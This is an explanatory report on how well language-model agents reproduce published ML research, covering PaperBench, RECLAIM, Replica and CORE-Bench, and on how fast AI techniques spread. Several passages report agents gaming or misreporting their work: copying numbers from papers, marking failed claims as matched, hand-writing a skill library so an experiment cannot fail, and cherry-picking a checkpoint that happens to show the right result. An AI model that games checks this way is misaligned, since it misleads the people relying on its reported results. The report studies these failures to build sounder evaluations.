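# Reproducing new AI research with language models, and how fast AI techniques spread

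## What counts as reproducing a method, and how do AI techniques spread?

Reproducing a machine-learning paper means obtaining results consistent with those reported in it. For most of the field's history, people did this by hand. A student or engineer read the paper, got the software working, ran the experiments on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models train) and compared the results. Language models can now attempt the whole job. This is useful for checking research, and it also matters for how fast AI advances spread, because rebuilding a published method is one way developers come to use someone else's idea.

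A typical reproduction starts on arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Moderators check that a submission is scholarly and on topic, but not that it is correct. About 24,000 new papers arrive each month. Someone downloads one as a PDF, gives it to a language model that can run commands on a rented GPU, and asks it to reproduce the paper's main result.

In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people did roughly this for 2,226 papers over 19 days, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wrote the instructions for their coding agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*. The agent takes a paper accepted at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), picks out its major claims and tests each one, using a GPU if the experiment needs it. The agent has to attempt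 the reproduction even if the paper has no released code. Hugging Face offered the first 750 people to sign up $20 each in GPU credit.

### Rerun, reimplementation and reproduction

A rerun uses the code that a paper's authors released. A reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description. Reproduction covers success by either route, and *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this wide sense. Its benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, consists of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, sorted by what their authors made public. "Run" papers come with code, data and trained weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). "Retrain" papers come without weights, so the agent has to train the model first. "Reimplement" papers come without code.

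Reimplementation is the harder route, largely because papers leave out details. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, note that even a paper's full source files may omit the training examples actually sampled, the random seeds, the conventions for preparing the data, or the rules for drawing the plots. Any of these can change a result without changing the algorithm as described, so two programmers can follow the same paper faithfully and get different numbers.

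Someone therefore has to decide how close a result must be to count as a reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues fix one target number per paper in advance, with a tolerance around it. For the paper introducing SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text with fewer computing resources, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. Hans and Bilionis have the agent write its own acceptance rule for each claim, because some claims concern the shape of a curve or the form of an equation, which no single number captures. This suits their papers, which are mostly about physics and dynamical systems, but it lets the system being tested set part of its own standard. When they ran the agent on the same paper several times, the rules differed between runs.

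A matching number is also weak evidence by itself, since the agent can copy it from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues use a separate language model to trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and an attempt that copies the number from the paper scores zero. Hans and Bilionis require the agent to link each figure or table to a recorded run, to the code and settings behind that run, and to the passage of the paper that justifies them.

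Researchers use the word "replication" for more than one of these things. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2026), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, call running existing code "reproduction" and rebuilding everything "replication". Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, also ask agents to "replicate" papers from scratch, but they use "reproduction" for a step within that task. A result counts as replicated once the agent's own code has produced it again on a fresh machine. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the 2019 NeurIPS conference, uses "replicable" only for work on different data and classes reimplementation under "robust".

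Researchers used "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently before AI agents existed. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted publications from many fields and found that some treat the words as synonyms, some call the minimum standard (same data, same methods, same results) reproduction, and some call that same standard replication. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020 and called the change relatively minor in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists eight related terms and calls the range "bewildering". A report that an agent "replicated" a paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent had the authors'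 code.

### Agents, harnesses and "zero-shot"

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, files and GPUs. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it stops or runs out of budget. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, receives a paper's PDF, plans an implementation, writes the files, runs tests and fixes errors until something works.

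A success rate depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits (some papers say "scaffold"). Salunkhe and colleagues deliberately use a minimal harness, with a command line, a way to request GPUs and no guidance tailored to any model, so that differences in score reflect the models. Hans and Bilionis build a more elaborate one. They observed that an agent with only a prompt often stops after reproducing part of a paper, loses track of which claim comes next, or counts a figure copied from the paper's own files as a success. Their harness makes the agent keep a written list of claims and work on one at a time, and outside checks determine when a claim is finished.

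Many tests grade attempts against a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. A rubric gives partial credit, so an agent can earn a respectable score for correct code without reproducing any of the paper's results.

A model may also have seen a paper, or its authors' code, during training if the paper came out before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make a model appear to be working from the paper it was given when it is actually recalling its training data. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that the risk is lower for papers whose authors never released code, since there is no official version to memorise.

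"Zero-shot" usually means that a language model performs a task with no worked examples in its prompt. For paper reproduction, a sensible definition also requires that the model was not trained on the particular paper and gets no human help during the attempt. Some systems do not meet even the usual definition. For example, one baseline in *What Papers Don't Tell You* is ReAct, an agent design whose prompt contains examples of people working through tasks step by step.

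Even where the label applies, it is only loosely accurate. The agent seldom gets the code right on the first try, but it can run the code, read the error message and try again. Salunkhe and colleagues report dozens to hundreds of such rounds in a single run. The agent may also have web access. Starace and colleagues let agents browse anything except a blacklist, which covers the original authors' code and any other online replications. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs for breaking that rule. They also give the agent a sheet of clarifications from the paper's authors, which someone starting from the arXiv PDF would lack.

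The feedback and the web access make it harder to measure strictly what a model can work out from a description. They matter less for the spread of techniques, because an engineer who wants a method working soon will let the agent search, test and debug as much as it needs.

### From paper to product

An idea's passage into general use consists of several events, and each has its own date.

| Event | What has happened | What fixes the date |
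|---|---|---|
| Publication | The authors make the method public | The posting on arXiv, or a company's announcement |
| First outside implementation | Someone outside the authors' team has code for the method that runs | The first version in a public code repository |
| Recovered result | Outside code gives the paper's number, within a tolerance | A logged experiment |
| Inclusion in a common library | A software package that many developers already use offers the method ready-made | The package's release notes |
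| Use in a trained model | Another developer trains a model with the method | The model's technical report, if it discloses the method |
| Release in a product | Customers use a system that contains the method | The launch date |

Code can run and still fail to recover a paper's result. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code and succeeded for 162. Once a method is in a library, developers can use it by calling a function, without reading the paper closely or rebuilding the method.

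The events need not come in this order, and some never happen. A company can put a method into a product and publish it later or not at all. Authors often release working code on the day of publication, so an outsider may recover the result by rerunning that code before anyone has reimplemented the method. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model check the released materials for a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% came with code, data and weights, and another 44% came with code and data but no weights. Only 13% had public data but no code.

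Authors have already released their code for about three in four of these papers, which limits what easier reimplementation can do for academic work. It can still help, because released code may not run on another group's machines, and a company may have to rewrite a method to use it in its own training system. The sample consists of conference papers that their authors had posted on arXiv, so it is weak evidence about methods from companies that publish a result and keep the code.

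### Technique lag and capability lag

The speed at which AI spreads can be measured by two different delays. Technique lag is the time from a method's first publication to its working use by someone else. If a laboratory posts a new training method on 1 March and someone else is using it to train a network on 29 March, the technique lag is four weeks. Capability lag is the time from one developer reaching a level of performance to another reaching it, by whatever route. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had trained a better one, Gopher, by December of that year, so the capability lag was seven months, based on the dates in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Outsiders could not have measured that lag at the time, because DeepMind did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021.

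Either lag can shrink without the other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a laboratory with little computing power to make better use of what it has: develop new algorithms and better data faster than its richer rivals, replicate the rivals' innovations, or use the rivals' models, for instance by training on text they generate. Replicating innovations depends directly on technique lag. Training on a stronger model's text, known as distillation, can bring a follower closer to the leader even while the leader's methods stay secret. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI, in a memo to US lawmakers, accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling American models.

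Conversely, a university group may get a new method running on a small network within days but never come near the performance achieved by the laboratory that invented it, because the group cannot afford the computing power to train a large network.

### How an advance changes hands

In the 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier uses "diffusion" for any event in which someone acquires an existing product of AI research. The product may be a trained model, a dataset, code or an idea about algorithms. Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion and gives examples of them from the years after GPT-3.

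- **Open publication.** The original developers make the product public, or permit it. The research collaboration BigScience did so with BLOOM, a model similar to GPT-3. BLOOM is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters.
- **Replication.** Someone trains a model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one and comes within 2% of its performance on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, just qualified in May 2022.
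- **Incremental research.** Someone makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better product. DeepMind's Gopher came about this way.
- **Multiple discovery.** Two groups reach the same idea independently. Cottier doubted that this had played a significant part for models like GPT-3, and guessed that without OpenAI's papers another developer would have needed about six more months to find either its capabilities or the scaling laws behind it (the 90% range runs from 1 to 18 months).

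Cottier uses "replication" in yet another sense, a demanding one that requires a whole trained model with matching performance. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the study because there was no sign that they had mattered so far. The study does not list distillation either.

Agents that can rebuild a method from its description most directly affect replication and incremental research, which require turning published ideas into working code. The Rethink Priorities study gives a rough estimate of the delay this step used to cause. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open-source code to build on delayed that model by two months, with a 90% range of one to six months. For Meta's OPT project, which probably had more money and talent, the guess is two weeks. Both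 figures are one analyst's judgement, but they are small compared with the two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Cottier names access to computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise.

Language models could help techniques spread sooner by making them easier to reimplement. How much sooner would depend on how reliably agents can do the work, and on how much of the delay between a paper's publication and others' use of its method was due to writing the code.

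## Can a model rebuild a method from the paper alone?

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests reimplementation. The best model at the time scored 21%. In August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported 93% for its model Qwen3.8-Max. Agents improved a great deal in those sixteen months, but the two scores come from different versions of the test, and graders don't run the agent's code in the version Qwen used.

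### The PaperBench task

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers that the 2024 ICML conference selected for talks or as highlights. The papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods. Starace and colleagues excluded papers whose experiments need several machines, papers that depend on a closed model such as GPT-4, and papers without enough detail to rebuild the work from the text. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help with the grading criteria. PaperBench therefore leaves out some of the hardest cases, including large training runs, and its papers are probably clearer than most.

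The agent receives the paper, a sheet of clarifications from its authors and a machine with one A10, a modest data-centre GPU. In OpenAI's experiments it had up to 12 hours. It must produce a code repository with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments from start to finish. The agent does not see the grading criteria, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter.

When the agent stops, the graders copy its repository to a fresh machine and run the script there. This lets them distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. The script may run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts in the 2025 experiments took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests most of them attempted only a small part of the experimental work.

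The graders then check the repository against the paper's rubric. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Across the 20 papers the rubrics contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. There are three types:

- **Code development** (3,674 criteria): the source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
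- **Execution** (4,076): the script has actually run a particular experiment.
- **Result match** (566): the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

The result criteria often require a trend rather than an exact number. For a paper about predicting which examples a language model will forget, for instance, the reproduction must show that removing one term from the prediction method lowers the average score in every set-up.

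### How the scoring works

The criteria sit at the ends of a tree. At the top is the whole paper, below it are the paper's main contributions, and below those are smaller and smaller requirements. A criterion scores 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise. Every requirement has a weight for its importance, and a parent's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

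Here s is a child's score and w is its weight. The score at the top of the tree is the paper's score, and a model's PaperBench score is the average over the 20 papers.

Suppose an invented paper has two contributions, a new training method with weight 3 and an ablation with weight 1. (An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see whether it mattered.) An agent's attempt might come out like this:

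| Contribution | Criterion | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | The code implements the method | Code | 2 | 1 |
| Training method | The script trains a network with it | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Training method | The network beats the older method | Result | 2 | 0 |
| Ablation | The code can switch the component off | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation | The script trains the reduced version | Execution | 1 | 0 |
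| Ablation | Accuracy falls without the component | Result | 2 | 0 |

The training method scores (2×1 + 1×1 + 2×0) / 5 = 0.6, and the ablation scores (1×1 + 1×0 + 2×0) / 4 = 0.25. The agent's score for the whole paper is (3×0.6 + 1×0.25) / 4 = 0.51, even though it reproduced none of the results.

Replicating a paper means matching its results, but Starace and colleagues deliberately gave credit for earlier steps too, because a test that counted only results would show little progress until agents could do nearly everything. The drawback is that very different attempts can get the same middling score. One agent may have fully reproduced half of a paper, while another may have written plausible code for all of it and run none.

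### A language model as the judge

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead. It grades one criterion at a time, using the paper and the most relevant files from the attempt. For a result criterion, it is given the script, the log and the files that the fresh run created, but not the source code. Grading an attempt this way costs about $66.

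To test this judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared its verdicts with theirs. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, while random guessing scores 0.49. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that the human grader also passed) and recall (the share of the human grader's passes that the judge also passed), so it is high only when both are high.

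The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so its verdict differed from the human grader's on about one criterion in six. Random errors partly cancel out when a score averages hundreds of criteria, but a consistent bias towards passing or failing would not. Two judges with different biases would therefore give the same attempt different scores.

### The 2025 scores

The original results are now out of date, since they cover models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored under 10%. Every model except Claude often stopped long before the 12-hour limit, with a message that it had either finished or hit a problem it could not solve.

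The scores depended heavily on the harness. Starace and colleagues tried a second one, IterativeAgent, which prevented the agent from ending the task and prompted it at each turn to do only the next step. With this harness, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, putting o1 ahead.

For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people tried each paper, in most cases with the same kind of GPU, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, these best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. In a longer comparison, o1 led for the first few hours because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first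 hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

The human figure suggests that even competent researchers don't normally score 100%. But it comes from a small sample and reflects only two days of work, while a full replication takes an expert at least several days.

### What Alibaba's 93% measures

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and said the model had reproduced published research experiments, but did not give a PaperBench score. Qwen reports a score of 93.0%, along with scores for four other models, in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the downloadable weights. The stated conditions are Code-Dev mode, the BasicAgent harness, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and an average of three runs of up to 12 hours each.

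OpenAI released a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, alongside the full test. Its graders skip the fresh run and check only the code-development criteria. The invented attempt in the table above would score 100% on Code-Dev, even though it reproduced nothing.

| Version | Model | Harness | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| Full test | o1 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 24.4% |
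| Code-Dev | o1 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| Code-Dev | Qwen3.7-Max | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.8 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| Code-Dev | Claude Fable 5 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| Code-Dev | GPT-5.6 Sol | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
| Code-Dev | Qwen3.8-Max | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

The 93% is therefore not comparable with the 21% or the human figure of 41%, which both come from the full test. The most comparable earlier score is o1's 43.4%, though it used a different harness and judge. Scores on one version also can't be reliably converted into scores on the other. For o1, Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two versions (0.48, where 1 would be perfect). The line they fitted to o1's scores would convert 93% on Code-Dev to about 47% on the full test, but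 a line fitted to one much weaker model is a poor guide to Qwen3.8-Max's score.

The rise on Code-Dev is still too large for a change of judge to explain easily. By August 2026, several models could read a paper and write code that a grader accepted as implementing most of the authors' work, compared with less than half for o1. Some of the gain may come from memorized code, since the authors' code is online for almost all of the 20 papers. Whether the new code would produce the papers' results is a separate question, which RECLAIM tests directly.

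### Twelve attempts at four papers

In July 2026 Hans and Bilionis reported a smaller experiment that did check results. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.4, inside the harness described earlier. The agent had the LaTeX source of each paper, including its figures, and any datasets the paper supplied or pointed to. It could work on a laptop or send heavier jobs to a university cluster whose GPU machines had eight H100s each. It was not allowed to use the authors' code.

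The twelve reproductions covered four papers, with three independent runs of each. Two from 2017 introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a physical equation as well as to fit data. One from 2016 introduced SINDy, a method for finding the equations behind a set of measurements. The fourth, which Bilionis co-wrote in 2023, presents a method for estimating physical fields and their uncertainty.

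The agent finished all twelve runs, each in 1.2 to 13 hours. It listed 158 claims to reproduce and recorded a match for every one. These matches are weaker evidence than a perfect record suggests, because the agent wrote the acceptance rules, the harness did not mark a run complete while any claim was unmatched, and the agent received up to ten queued prompts to keep going if it stopped early.

Hans and Bilionis therefore made a second check that did not depend on the agent's rules. They took 13 numerical claims from three of the papers and set a fixed threshold for each, based on the accuracy the paper reported. Three runs per paper gave 39 comparisons, and 37 fell within the threshold. The agent had marked both misses as matched. In one, its solution to the Schrödinger equation had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%. In the other, its estimate of a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes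 equations, which describe fluid flow, was off by 16.4% against a threshold of 10%.

Results within the threshold could still vary widely between runs. For one coefficient in Burgers' equation, another model of fluid flow, the errors in the three runs were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three count as successes, although the largest error is about 500 times the smallest. Someone who ran the agent only once would not know which of these errors their result had.

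This is good evidence that an agent can recover real numerical results from a paper's text when the experiments are fairly small. It is weaker evidence about new AI research, because the study covered only four papers, all three to ten years old. Hans and Bilionis also did not run the agent without their harness, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed to the success.

### Recreating a missing figure

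*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of tasks that covers far more papers but requires reproducing less of each. It contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, a language model finds a figure of experimental results and blanks it out in the PDF. The agent gets the rest of the paper, including the figure's caption, and has to recreate the figure by running the experiment.

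The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU. It may use the internet but may not download the original paper or any code derived from it. Many of the original experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent may shrink them, for example by training a smaller model for fewer steps, but it must explain its changes in a write-up.

A matching picture is not enough for a high score. The rubric has five parts, each worth between 0 and 1, and the total is their average:

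- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's scientific claim
- whether the code implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and hardware
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each figure without seeing the figure. For example, one rubric is for a 2002 paper on recurrent neural networks (networks that process a sequence step by step). The paper compares a standard network with one that has extra "peephole" connections, on a task that requires precise timing. An agent that builds and trains both networks can get full marks for implementation. It gets about half if it uses the same library network for both and changes only a setting, and nothing if it trains only one of them. GPT-5.5, running as a coding agent, judges the results. It has ten minutes with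 the original figure, the agent's files and a full record of what the agent did, and it can rerun the code.

### Training a model to direct a coding agent

Falck and colleagues used Replica to train a model called Faraday. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and had it direct Codex, which does the programming. Faraday reads the paper, plans the experiment, gives Codex small jobs, examines the results and decides what to do next. It is told not to write code itself. In the final stage of training and in the tests, Codex ran on GPT-5.5, which has around 5 trillion parameters according to an outside estimate cited by Falck and colleagues.

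The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, the judge scored them, and the training favoured the attempts that did better than the others in their group. The judge also estimated which steps of an attempt had contributed most, and the training gave those steps more credit. When Falck and colleagues removed this extra credit late in training, performance collapsed within about 50 training steps.

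The 68 held-out tasks all came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. On these, Faraday scored on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone in Codex, and it beat both on 60% of the tasks. It beat both on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those, so that result is not zero-shot.

The gain seems to come from the training, because the original Qwen model did worse than every other agent when it directed the same Codex. Rewriting the prompt did not close the gap. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the instructions for Codex 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts, but the final version did not perform meaningfully better than the first.

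Faraday was trained to score well with the same judge that scored it against Claude and GPT-5.5, which seriously complicates the comparison. Some of its lead could come from fitting that judge's scoring rather than from better science, so it matters a great deal how closely the judge agrees with human experts.

That agreement is modest. In the first of two studies, 19 people with PhDs or working towards them ranked six attempts at the same figure, without knowing which system had made each one. Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement between the judge and the humans was 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The humans agreed with each other only a little more, at 0.30. A simpler judge with no tailored rubric reached 0.15 with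 the humans. The study used ten figures on which the two automated judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases may well be higher.

In the second study's 41 comparisons, 11 experts ranked Faraday's work above Claude's 80% of the time, above GPT-5.5's 88% of the time, and above both 71% of the time. But Falck and colleagues included only attempts that the judge had already scored at least 0.2 higher for Faraday, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts usually agreed with the judge when it scored Faraday much higher, but as Falck and colleagues point out, this does not establish that they would prefer Faraday's work on a typical task.

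### What papers leave out, and how agents fill the gaps

The papers that Hans and Bilionis used omit more than random seeds and sampled data points. The SINDy paper gives the full equations for one example but omits the amount of noise added to the data and the settings used to estimate rates of change.

When a paper leaves out details, an agent can often get past the gaps by trial and error, because a bad guess tends to produce a bad result. The Hans and Bilionis harness makes the agent write down each missing detail as a question, along with the value it assumed and the test that supported the choice. One of the three runs on the first physics-informed paper needed 71 recorded executions, 11 of which the agent later discarded. The other two needed 12 each.

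An agent cannot fill some gaps this way. For another SINDy example, fluid flow past a cylinder, the paper describes the simulation but does not include the simulated data or fully explain how the authors processed it. The agent recovered the right form of equation and shape of motion, but nobody could check its coefficients digit by digit.

In PaperBench, the authors' clarifications supply settings missing from the paper, so an agent does not lose marks for failing to guess them.

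In Replica the agent has a harder decision, because it must choose what to simplify so that it can finish within the hour. Falck and colleagues examined the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest and found that the other agents had often simplified away what the experiment was supposed to test.

One figure in the paper on Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, shows that skills Voyager learns while exploring help it with new tasks later. Faraday's version explored, learned skills and then used them. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skill library by hand, including skills that solved the new tasks, so its experiment could not show whether learned skills transfer.

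Another figure, from the same 2002 paper on recurrent networks, shows trained networks producing a regular rhythm. Training failed at first for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. The Codex agent working for Faraday proposed setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, used special starting values and extra training objectives to push its network towards the rhythm, then picked a saved version that happened to show the right result.

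In a third case, GPT-5.5 tried to rebuild a 2018 method for designing molecules, in which a neural network turns points in an abstract space into new molecules. GPT-5.5 simplified the network so much that it could no longer generate molecules, and every molecule in GPT-5.5's figure came from the existing dataset.

Falck and colleagues picked these cases because Faraday did so much better in them, so they show a kind of failure but not how common it is. The failure matters in practice because a developer who took over Claude's Voyager code would have a plausible figure but no working method for learning skills.

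Faraday made poor choices too. For four of the original papers, Falck and colleagues showed authors how Faraday had tried to reproduce one of their figures. One author praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and one found an implementation closer to the paper's equation than expected. Others complained that a simplified problem was probably too easy, part of a write-up was particularly bad and some of the code was needlessly convoluted. Faraday also failed to reproduce several results that Falck and colleagues are confident are sound, so an agent's failure to reproduce a result is not good evidence that the paper is wrong.

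Falck and colleagues found that recent papers were harder for every agent they tested, and that papers on language models were among the hardest. They suggest that recent papers may be harder because training data contains less discussion of them, and because recent experiments tend to use more computing power, which makes it harder to find a small version that still tests the same idea.

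## How often do agents recover a new paper's actual results?

Agents can now rerun working research code almost every time, but they recover a new paper's main result much less often, especially when the paper has no released code. In RECLAIM, the benchmark of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. Among papers without code, the best agent reproduced 15%. The four models tested were not the strongest available, so the best agents of 2026 would probably score higher.

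### Rerunning code that already works

CORE-Bench covers the easiest kind of reproduction, in which the agent gets a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the output. Siegel and colleagues built the benchmark in 2024 from Code Ocean, a website where researchers post code with its data and the software it needs. They kept a paper only if they had confirmed that its code would run. At the hardest level, the agent has a README file but no ready-made software environment or instructions for running the code, so it must work out which packages to install and which script to run.

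In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched agents' logs for flaws in the benchmark's hardest level. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut. They repaired or removed these tasks and added ten new ones to create version 1.1, which has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

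The top-scoring agent on version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called CORE-Agent, solved all 39 tasks. Several versions of OpenAI's Codex solved 38, but a difference of one task is too small to rank them by. Nadgir and colleagues also wrote 19 tasks drawn mostly from physics, engineering and economics, in case developers had tuned their agents to the original fields. Two versions of Codex solved all 19.

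The harness made a large difference, and no single harness suited every model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | The developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent was the best harness for Claude Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4, which solved 20 tasks in it and 37 in Codex. GPT-5.4 had the same reasoning setting in both of those runs, though different settings may partly explain some of the other gaps. More than half of the failures in CORE-Agent came from calculating the wrong quantity, while agents in OpenCode more often failed to install software, gave up, or ran out of time trying one fix after another.

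Agents also judged their own work poorly. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex agents repeatedly and asked each one afterwards how confident it was. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%, and they were no more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

Near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench therefore show that agents can rerun code that someone has already made work. Much released code is less complete or less faithful to its paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had a language model compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, but only 8 had code that the model could find for every result it traced. The model reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that did something different from what the paper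 described. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect, so the problem looks real, although the model may have overlooked some code that was there.

### RECLAIM: one number and one attempt

RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, uses papers as their authors released them. Its 100 papers are split across the three tiers described earlier, with 34 in Run, 33 in Retrain and 33 in Reimplement. Salunkhe and colleagues checked by hand that the released materials were accessible, and left out papers that depend on a paid model.

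A paper's headline result tends to come from its largest model or longest list of tests, but a smaller experiment often supports the same claim. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore took each paper's target number from the experiment that supported the claim with the least compute. They then estimated how much GPU time that experiment needed and gave the agent a matching allowance, up to 96 hours on an H100. Only 20 of the papers gave enough information to take the estimate directly from the text.

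The SharpZO paper shows what a task involves. Training a network normally takes a forward pass, in which the network processes some examples, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network to reduce its errors. SharpZO adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only forward passes. It tries small changes to a set of numbers fed in with the text and compares the results to estimate which changes help.

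The target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, after training on 16 labelled images per category. The agent has this number but must find the settings in the paper. It must then install the software, obtain CLIP and the images, train with the paper's method, and measure accuracy on the test images. If it trains on more than 16 images per category, it has run the wrong experiment, even if the accuracy matches.

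The agent gets up to 300 rounds of commands. It can open a web page if it knows the address, but it has no general web search. Nobody helps it during the attempt, and each agent tries each paper once.

Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the logs and output files and grades the attempt from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and Salunkhe and colleagues call 6 or more "a partial result or better". Three people also graded the runs without seeing Claude's scores. Their verdicts on which runs had reproduced the result agreed with Claude's at an F1 of 0.82, about the same as for PaperBench's judge, although that judge grades single criteria rather than whole attempts.

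| Tier | What the agent must do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Run the released code and model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Train the model with the released code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | Write the code from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The four agents together succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%. In the Reimplement tier they succeeded in 13 of 132.

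Having the authors' code helped DeepSeek, which reproduced 14 of 34 papers in the Run tier but only 4 of 33 in the Reimplement tier. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's drop from Run to Retrain could be due to chance, and the other three agents did about equally well in those two tiers. So the evidence that missing code hurts reproduction is much stronger than the evidence that missing weights hurt it.

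The equal tiers overrepresent papers without code. Weighting DeepSeek's results by each tier's actual share of NeurIPS 2025 papers gives a success rate of about 30% for a typical paper that an agent could attempt. This may be too high, because RECLAIM leaves out the most expensive experiments.

Agents achieved partial results much more often than full reproductions. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek achieved at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers, Muse Spark, a model from Meta, on 23, and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, on 9. Full reproduction rates varied less, from 15% to 27%. The better models were much better at getting an experiment to work but only somewhat better at matching the paper's reported number.

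### Why the attempts fell short

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and label its main outcome:

| Main outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the number was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
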